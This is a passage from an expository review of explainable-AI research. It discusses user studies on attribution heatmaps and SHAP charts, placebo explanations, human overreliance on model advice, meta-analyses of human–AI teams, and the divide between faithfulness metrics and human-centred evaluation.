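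Participants who predicted the classifier's output well could not always describe its rule. Of the 23 most accurate participants who saw correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned to recognise the shape without being able to describe it.

Participants' sense that they understood the classifier was a poor guide to the accuracy of their predictions. With correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were little better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct and mostly not at all otherwise, so a lender that surveys its officers about a new chart would learn least from their answers when the chart is wrong.

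Every group in this experiment saw a heatmap, so we can't tell whether a misplaced highlight is worse than no highlight. The simulated classifier also never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't test how well people spot errors.

### Why comparisons of real methods find no clear link

Baer and colleagues review three earlier studies that compared existing attribution methods and checked whether those with better faithfulness scores helped people more. Colin and colleagues showed people saliency maps with a model's outputs, then asked them to predict its outputs for new images from the maps alone. The study found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's accuracy, and on some datasets the link was negative. Nguyen and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), found no relationship between faithfulness scores and the accuracy of people who classified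 images with a model's help. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map using questionnaires, tests of understanding and faithfulness scores, and which map came out best depended on the measure used.

These results seem to conflict with the controlled experiment, but several explanations could reconcile them. Attribution maps differ in clutter and blur as well as faithfulness, so a more faithful map may be harder to read. The methods in these studies often had similar scores, and a small difference in score may not noticeably change what people do. People can also recognise a bird in a photograph without any map, and Nguyen's participants often succeeded when the heatmap was badly placed. The scores may also be unreliable, since different tests of faithfulness rank the same methods differently.

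Large errors in explanations seem to harm people's decisions. In an experiment by Morrison and colleagues, deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds with AI support, particularly if they were not experts. Spitzer and colleagues found the same for architectural styles, and their participants also did worse when they later worked alone. But both experiments used explanations that plainly contradicted the picture or the task. Nobody has shown that the differences between methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are large enough to affect what people understand.

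### When the explanation gives away the answer

In forward simulation, some types of explanation let people predict the model's output without understanding how the model works. Our loan applicant has Shapley values of 6, 6 and −4 against a baseline with a score of 0, and the lender refuses anyone above 5. An officer who has never seen the formula can add up the three bars, get 8 and correctly predict a refusal. She has learned that the bars add up to the score, but not how the model treats lateness or debt.

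People do exactly this. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high quality. Some saw bars with signs, pointing towards one class or the other. They all settled on the same strategy, which was to add up the bars roughly or compare the largest ones. Others saw only the size of the contributions that supported the prediction, with no opposing bars. These students used several strategies:

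- recalling earlier wines with similar values for the important features
- guessing from experience which way each feature pushed, then adding up the bars
- looking for patterns in the importance scores alone, regardless of the wine's actual values

The last of these is a misunderstanding, because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some students stopped using the unsigned bars and relied on a few features that had seemed important earlier.

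The researchers then tested 335 people online on three datasets with five features each. People who could see signed bars predicted the model's output significantly better than people who had never seen an explanation, but this is hard to interpret because they could read the answer off the bars. More convincingly, when the researchers took the bars away, people who had trained with them still generally did better than people who had trained without them. They must have learned something about the model that they could apply to new cases. The researchers had excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension test, so this may not hold for users who struggle with the chart.

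CoAX is a computer model of these strategies. A virtual participant stores past cases, recalls the most similar ones, and forgets older ones. After fitting the model to each person's answers, the researchers inferred that 32% to 65% of those who had trained with signed bars, depending on the dataset, still tried to add up contributions from memory once the bars were gone, while the rest relied on a few features. In simulations, virtual participants who could see signed bars did as well after one training case as after 13, as we would expect if they were adding up the bars rather than learning from the training cases.

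CoAX closely matched each group's average accuracy, but the evidence that it captures individual reasoning is mixed. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared it with standard machine-learning models on a measure that penalises extra parameters. For people who saw signed bars, a small neural network scored better than CoAX (21.3 against 25.7; lower is better).

### Guessing a masked image

Prabhakaran and colleagues also report a forward-simulation test of their image method, MorphoSHAP. They showed photographs to 43 people. Each photograph was hidden except for the most important region according to one of four methods, and the visible area was the same size for every method. Participants answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure".

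| Method | Correct answers | Choice of clearest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not reported |

This test doesn't measure how well people understand the network, because the correct answer was the object's true class and not the network's output. For the beagle photograph that a network labelled "grass", a faithful method would reveal the grass, and the participant would probably fail to identify the beagle. An unfaithful method that revealed the beagle would get full marks. The test therefore rewards methods that find the object, whatever the network used. Unsurprisingly, Grad-CAM came first, even though it can highlight regions that could not have affected the prediction.

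This would be a real test of forward simulation if it included photographs that the network gets wrong and asked participants what the network predicted. The results do show that people don't always perform best with the explanation they prefer. Participants did best with Grad-CAM but chose it least often of the three methods with reported preferences. The main text states that participants decided fastest with MorphoSHAP, but the appendix reports no significant difference in decision time.

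### Explanations with nothing in them

People who do better with a chart than without one may simply be paying more attention because the task looks technical. Researchers can test for this with a placebo explanation, which looks like a real attribution but consists of random numbers.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used placebos in an experiment with 796 people. Participants compared two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Each person saw one type of bar chart throughout, showing SHAP values, random numbers or the weights of a linear model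 fitted by ridge or lasso regression. The weights described the linear models without approximation.

| Chart | Right choices overall | With 19 features | With 27 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random numbers | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |

SHAP did best overall, almost entirely because of its results on the dataset with 27 features. SHAP users were 19.5 points above chance on that dataset, but a placebo of random numbers produced more than half of that gain. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with an uninformative chart went against their instructions and picked the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown. This rule would have given the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, which closely matches the placebo results.

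Real explanations could also do worse than random ones. With 27 features, ridge users were 13.5 points below the placebo group. The number of features in the chart, which ranged from one to 19, made no detectable difference.

The participants were choosing between models, as a developer might, rather than using a model's advice, as a loan officer would. But the experiment still gives a reason to be cautious about any study that compares an explanation only with no explanation.

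### Overreliance

An explanation can help people decide with a model's advice only by changing when they follow it. Overreliance means following wrong advice. Suppose the lender's model gives the right advice for 80 of 100 applicants. An officer who sees only the advice follows it 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. When she also sees a chart that makes all the advice look well founded, she follows right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Since she can only approve or refuse, she decides correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice.

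| | Advice only | Advice with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that she follows, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice that she rejects, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| **Right decisions, of 100** | **76** | **76** |
| Right decisions if the model is right for only 50 of 100 | 70 | 55 |

With the chart, she follows the model's advice more often, but her decisions are no better. If the model is less accurate, the same chart makes her decisions much worse. To improve them, the chart would have to persuade her more when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

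Experiments have found this kind of indiscriminate persuasion. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system, with highlighted words as explanations in a text-classification task and explanations by experts in a multiple-choice task. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, cite the finding that explanations could make people accept more of an AI's predictions, whether or not acceptance was justified. In a house-price experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), participants who saw SHAP values tended to give estimates closer to the model's, but a modified version of SHAP did not have this effect. Moving closer to a model is sensible if it is usually right, so this result alone doesn't prove overreliance.

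*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest case of people understanding a model better without making better decisions. Its participants also worked with predictions of house prices. According to Dinu and colleagues' summary, people were better at simulating a model if it used fewer features. But Bin Rawshan and colleagues report from the same paper that explanations could make people worse at noticing the model's mistakes, and that several large experiments found no benefit. An officer who can follow every step of a calculation may be less likely to ask whether the result makes sense.

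Pafla and colleagues tested explanations for a language model that answered questions about short texts, with half its answers deliberately wrong. Some of the 136 participants saw words highlighted by Integrated Gradients, a version of LRP or other people. Others saw an explanation written by a person or ChatGPT, and control groups saw no explanation. Participants found human highlights more helpful than those from the two attribution methods, but performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Two control groups had higher average scores than the groups with LRP, human highlights and ChatGPT explanations.

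The people who trusted the model most and were most satisfied with its explanations tended to perform worst. Integrated Gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet its users had the highest average score. The researchers describe the dilemma that a good explanation for a wrong answer makes the answer more convincing. They also point out that distrust helps participants when the model is right 50% of the time, for the reason shown in the last row of the loan table. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the most trusting participants might well have performed best.

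### Do people and models do better together?

We can compare a human–AI team with the person working alone, or with whichever of the person and the model does better alone. These comparisons give very different impressions of the team. If our officer gets 70 of 100 decisions right by herself and 76 with advice, the advice has helped her. But the model alone would have got 80 right, so the lender would have done better to follow it every time.

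Published experiments show the same pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If people score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. Their 2024 analysis covered mostly older, non-generative systems.

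| Human–AI teams compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. The second row of the 2026 analysis uses only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Removing outliers reduces that row's estimate to −0.20.

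AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers.

Neither row shows the effect of an explanation by itself, since the advice alone could account for the gain over people. In the 2024 analysis, explanations did not make teams better than their stronger member. In the 2026 analysis, teams outperformed people alone by more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence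 about attribution charts for predictions such as loan scores.

The most relevant comparison is between advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. Pafla and colleagues cite a review that searched hundreds of papers for suitable classification experiments and found nine. Together, the nine experiments showed no significant benefit from adding an explanation, but they are too few to rule out a small benefit, or a large one under particular conditions.

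### Conditions under which explanations help

Feedback may be one such condition. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies gave any participants the correct answer after each case. Without feedback, an officer can't discover that the model is unreliable for, say, self-employed applicants, no matter how many charts she sees.

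The researchers again compared teams with the better of the person or the model working alone. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This fits the idea that explanations contain clues about when to trust a model, but people need feedback to learn what the clues mean.

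The evidence is still weak, because only 24 of the results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study had varied only the feedback. Feedback can also be hard to provide in practice. In lending, for example, a default may take years to happen, and the lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

A second condition is that the explanation makes the advice quick to check. Suppose a model answers a question about a long contract and highlights the clause it used. A reader can check the answer against that clause within seconds. The attribution for our loan applicant doesn't allow this, because the numbers 6, 6 and −4 don't show whether she will repay. Fok and Weld, whose argument Pafla and colleagues cite, think that explanations based on feature importance usually fail because they seldom let a person verify the recommendation, even though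 they may indicate which features were relevant.

This may also explain why highlighting did not help in the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, although each correct answer was in the text. The passages were short, so people could also check the answers without highlights. Highlights should save more effort in longer texts that people don't want to read in full.

Attributions for tabular data can sometimes help people decide. If a loan officer sees that late payments contributed most to a refusal, and she knows that the bank's own error caused them, she has a good reason to overrule the model. The attribution helps by directing her to a fact that she can check and the model lacks. Most experiments with online participants don't test this, because the participants see the same features as the model and usually know less about the subject.

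Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, for instance by asking the officer to record her own decision first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call such measures cognitive forcing and report that they can reduce overreliance. In the training that Bin Rawshan and colleagues designed, people similarly made a prediction before they saw the explanation and the answer, and pilot studies supported this step. But the officer's first decision is useful only if she has some skill at the task, and recording it takes time on every case, including the many that the model gets right.

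A simple count of studies therefore understates the positive results. What people learned from attributions in the CoAX experiment lasted after the charts were removed, and nearly half of the people shown correct heatmaps in the curve experiment became good at predicting the classifier. Both groups got feedback during training, and neither had to judge whether the model was wrong, which is the harder part of using its advice to make decisions.

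Some of the null results may reflect the experiments more than the explanations. Many experiments used crowdworkers, who tended to benefit less from AI than other participants in the 2026 meta-analysis. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some experiments do not give participants enough information to identify the right answer even with perfect reasoning, in which case no chart could have improved their decisions.

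## How has the separation of the two problems shaped research?

Researchers have tried to make computer decisions understandable to non-experts since the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) takes up an idea from that period, an interface that offers several kinds of explanation and lets users ask follow-up questions. Chromik's requirements for the interface include being faithful to the system, as well as using natural language and taking into account what the user already believes.

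Different people now usually work on the two problems. Bove and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers mostly study faithfulness and robustness, while other fields study users' needs, prior beliefs and reasoning. A typical machine-learning paper proposes an attribution method and scores it with automatic tests, whereas a typical paper on human–computer interaction takes an existing method and tests a display on people. For example, Carvallo and colleagues compared ways of highlighting words but took the attention weights as given.

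### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a way to connect the two kinds of work. They distinguish three levels of evaluation, which a lender could apply as follows:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | the intended users, doing their real task | loan officers decide on applications with and without attributions |
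| Human-grounded | lay people, doing a simplified task | online participants predict the model's output from a bar chart |
| Functionally grounded | nobody | a program measures how many features an explanation uses |

The third level costs the least, but its automatic scores are only a proxy for experiments with people. If a researcher claims that an explanation is better because it uses fewer features, someone should already have shown that people benefit from fewer features. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept automatic scores when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They consider it essential that the three levels inform each other.

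Later work changed what the levels mean. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, uses the functional level to check whether an explanation reflects the model and the human level to check whether it is useful. An automatic score therefore counts as a measure of faithfulness in its own right, and researchers can report it without an experiment on people. This suits attribution, because people can't see whether an attribution is faithful, but it removes a reason to go on to the human level. The survey adds that language researchers rarely run application-grounded evaluations, which take a long time and apply to only one use.

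### Do researchers design explanations for themselves?

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argue that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what makes a good explanation for anyone else. They warn of "inmates running the asylum", a phrase from Alan Cooper's book about programmers who design software for themselves instead of its users.

Miller and colleagues' evidence was a 2017 workshop's reading list of 17 papers on explainable AI. Only one paper based its algorithm on findings about how people explain things. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, four used data on human behaviour. They call this scan illustrative and don't demand an experiment with people in every paper.

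Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on more than 250 publications from the social sciences to describe what people expect of an explanation. Three of his findings bear directly on attribution:

- **People ask why one thing happened instead of another.** "Because he was hot" explains why Mr Jones opened the window instead of leaving it shut, but not why he didn't turn on the air conditioning. In an attribution, the baseline supplies the alternative, so a default baseline may answer a question nobody asked.
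- **People expect one or two causes.** A complete attribution lists a share for every feature, so somebody has to choose which ones to show.
- **Explaining is a social act.** People adapt an explanation to what they think the listener believes, which a fixed chart can't do.

### The 2026 surveys

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in recent research. They collected 617 explainability papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The papers are described as dating from 2023–2024, although the table also includes ICLR 2025. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. They then did the same for 79 papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 108 from ACL, a language conference.

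| The paper claims to | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| propose a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| define explainability or interpretability formally | 11% | 0% | 4% |

The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could be anywhere between about 70% and 96%. The smaller percentages could also be wrong, because a model that wrongly answered "yes" for 11% of papers would produce a figure of 11% even if none had run a user study. However, user studies are fairly easy to recognise in a paper, and the share of papers with one was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences.

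The survey left out human–computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common, so it can't show how often researchers on that side of the division take a method as given.

A user study doesn't necessarily connect the two problems. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) introduces the attribution method FeatureSHAP and reports a survey of 37 practitioners on six examples of its output. One question was whether the attributions matched the practitioners' own understanding, which tests plausibility.

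Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods on a recent project. Feature attribution was by far the most common type, used by 24 of them (70.6%), who named 16 different techniques. Their two most common complaints match the two problems:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| I didn't know how to check the quality of the explanations | 15 (44.1%) |
| It was hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 (44.1%) |
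| I had trouble fitting the method into my workflow | 13 (38.2%) |
| I chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 (52.9%) |
| I chose the method because rigorous research supported it | 10 (29.4%) |
| I used a quantitative metric to check correctness | 12 (35.3%) |
| I ran a user study to check correctness | 4 (11.8%) |

Despite these complaints, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. People who liked explanation methods may have been more willing to answer. The researchers also cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

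The survey is small, and 24 of its respondents worked at universities, so it provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues also conclude that practitioners ignore quantitative metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter in practice. But they didn't ask for reasons, and respondents may not have known the metrics or had time to use them.

Of the 34 respondents, 21 included machine-learning researchers and practitioners in their intended audience. This weakens Miller's charge, because someone who builds a debugging tool for colleagues can reasonably start from what she would find useful herself. The charge still applies to the 17 respondents who wrote for experts in other fields and the ten who wrote for non-experts.

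### The case for keeping the problems apart

One argument for separation is that testing each stage alone makes it easier to find a fault in the model, the attribution or the display. Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of correctness by shifting the highlight while keeping the same type of display. Kaufman and colleagues changed the display but kept the contributions the same. Bove and colleagues want developers to check faithfulness first, because the check doesn't require users and because later results are hard to interpret if the explanation is wrong.

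The best reply is that a test needs a standard of correctness, and the standard for an attribution depends on the question it is meant to answer. For the lender's two identical columns, (1, 0) suited a developer and (½, ½) suited an auditor. A faithfulness test can't settle which is correct until someone says what the attribution is for.

Bove and colleagues add that an explanation can fail even if every part works. Suppose a model treats two applicants very differently because they fall on either side of a sharp threshold. Faithful attributions will differ just as sharply. If the applicants consider themselves nearly identical and compare their letters, they will see a contradiction, even though the model, the attributions and the letters would each pass if tested separately.

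This reply limits the argument for separate testing but doesn't refute it, because separate tests can rule out a bad method even if they can't always choose between two good ones. Adebayo and colleagues exposed the fault in Guided Backpropagation by randomising the model's weights, without knowing who would use the maps or why.

The other argument for separation is that researchers who tune explanations for approval may make false ones more persuasive. Miller and colleagues themselves report that people prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with what they already believe, and that the probability of a cause being true is not their main criterion. People also disproportionately favour simple explanations over more likely ones. A method tuned on such judgements might blame our applicant's refusal on her late payments alone, because that is simpler than the true account,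 in which lateness and debt multiply each other. Chromik warns that companies could exploit this with placebo explanations.

Moshkovitz and colleagues would avoid tuning for approval by measuring whether people do a task better with an explanation, instead of asking whether they find it convincing. This is a good response to that problem, but a separate test of faithfulness is still needed, because in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, users performed better with highlights that were all false as explanations.

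### The case against

The main objection to separating the two problems is that nobody can say what a good explanation is without knowing who will use it and for what. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish four groups. Developers want to find faults in a model, operators such as doctors and bankers want to make decisions with it, validators such as auditors want to assess it, and the people affected by the model want to understand or contest a decision. The paper argues that designers should decide who needs the explanation and what it should cover before they choose how to deliver it.

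For attribution, these choices affect the computation as well as the display. Suppose our applicant asks why the lender refused her when it accepted others. A designer who receives only the finished numbers (6, 6, −4) can't answer her with any chart or wording, because they were computed against a baseline of zeros rather than accepted applicants.

Defenders of separation can reply that someone only has to write down the question the attribution should answer. Once the output, features, baseline and value function are fixed, whether the numbers are correct doesn't depend on who reads them, so one team can compute and test them while another works on the display. I find this convincing in principle, but it requires one team to pass the specification to the other. In the practitioner survey, nine of the 34 respondents said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters, which suggests that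 the specification often isn't passed on.

A second objection is that separation leaves nobody responsible for whether the explanations benefit anyone. A researcher can improve a faithfulness score for years without checking. Moshkovitz and colleagues call such scores a "phantom" category of evaluation, precise but without practical meaning.

The strongest defence comes from the history of deep learning, where researchers found useful methods long before anyone could explain why they worked. Explanation methods may also prove useful before their foundations are established. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in the rising accuracy of its predictions, while explanation research has no such signal. The conflicting results of the faithfulness tests support their argument, although a test that exposes a broken method does provide a limited signal.

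### From features to concepts and components

Meanwhile, much of the field has turned to studying the inside of the network. Concept-based methods search a model's internal values for properties a person could name, such as stripes. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those values down into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct the calculation a network performs. The table lists the conferences by date and shows how many papers in the 2026 survey were mainly about each topic. A paper can count towards more than one topic.

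| Conference | Feature attribution | Concepts | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 24% | 34% | 8% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 18% | 32% | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 15% | 28% | 20% |
| ICML 2024 | 25% | 26% | 17% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 11% | 33% | 23% |
| ICLR 2025 | 15% | 34% | 30% |

The share of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose steeply, while the share on concepts stayed about level. The share on feature attribution seems to have declined unevenly. The first row is the least reliable because, judging from its percentages, it covers only about 38 papers. The survey may also have missed some attribution papers, since it searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable" but not for "attribution" or "saliency". Only four of the 34 practitioners used mechanistic interpretability.

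The newer methods have more in common with feature attribution than their names suggest. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Building Bridges, Not Walls*, compare it with data attribution, which scores training examples, and component attribution, which scores parts of the network such as neurons or layers. The same techniques appear in all three:

| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
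|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter one at a time | occlusion | leave-one-out, which retrains the model without one example | causal tracing |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Approximate with gradients | gradient × input | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Component attribution has therefore inherited some of the difficulties of feature attribution. Causal tracing runs a model on the original input, on a corrupted copy, and on the corrupted copy with one component's original value restored. Suppose the lender's network first computes h = u² in an internal unit and then the score, hd − 4j. For our applicant, h is 4. If the corrupted copy sets every feature to zero, restoring h to 4 doesn't change the score, because debt is still zero. But if we set h to zero in the original run, the score falls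 by 12. The unit's contribution is 0 or 12 depending on the direction of the test, just as the contribution of lateness was 0 or 12 depending on the order of arrival. The corrupted copy acts as a baseline, and a different copy would give different results.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge another view, in which the techniques shared by feature, data and component attribution matter less than their differences in purpose. Data attribution grew out of practical work such as selecting training data, and component attribution grew out of attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The three can also complement each other. For example, feature attribution may give no sign that a model relies on a sensitive feature, while component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

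The presentation problem is harder for components in one respect, because they don't come with names. A loan officer can understand a bar labelled "debt" but not one labelled "unit 4,112". Someone first has to work out what the unit responds to and describe it, and the description can be wrong even if the score is right. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers haven't defined what a "concept" is, and that settings such as an autoencoder's sparsity have no stated link to what the autoencoder explains.

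Of the six types of method that Dhar and colleagues compare, they recommend only counterfactuals for the people a decision affects. They rate feature attribution as best suited to developers and validators, and sparse autoencoders and the tracing of internal circuits as suited only to developers. These ratings are judgements, not results of user tests. A narrower audience makes presentation easier, but displays can still mislead developers. Many of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed had no principled way to settle conflicts between charts.

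Dhar and colleagues also report that researchers on explainable AI and on mechanistic interpretability mostly work in parallel. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work on model internals from their criticism if its goal is scientific understanding, but not if a paper claims that its results will help a doctor or an auditor.

### Joining the problems through tasks and actions

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did that task with that method, such as how well doctors identified pneumonia in patients under 30 with the help of a small decision tree. An algorithm could then find tasks with similar results and predict which method would suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that tasks were likely to resemble each other because of time pressure and the user's expertise.

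Filling the table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs an experiment. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still list a standard benchmark for explanations among the field's open problems.

They propose using automatic scores only after testing them on a particular task. Suppose a lender wants its officers to catch refusals based on a wrongly recorded late payment. It could give groups of officers attributions from different methods and count how many errors each group catches. If methods with better infidelity scores led officers to catch more errors, the lender could use that score to screen new methods for this task. If not, it should stop using the score for this purpose, however reasonable it looks. Properties such as stability and brevity would need the same test.

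This restores the link that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted between automatic scores and people. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that it can't fully replace experiments. One reason is that a score may stop predicting performance once researchers design new methods to do well on it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want designers to state what each user may change in response to an explanation and how the change takes effect. In our example, a developer can retrain the model, a loan officer can correct a record or overrule a decision, and the applicant can pay off a debt or contest the refusal. An attribution that reveals a faulty rule is useful to the developer, but the officer can do little with it unless the lender gives her a way to report the rule. Researchers in human–computer interaction have long treated transparency and control as connected, and their work suggests that explanations without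 control can frustrate people.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-question checklist to change what researchers publish. The questions are whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness against that goal, names a concrete use, and evaluates the method with people in that setting. They don't expect any single paper to meet all five. They also ask reviewers to treat a well-posed problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in itself, since researchers have little reason to spend months on a user study if conferences mainly reward new methods.
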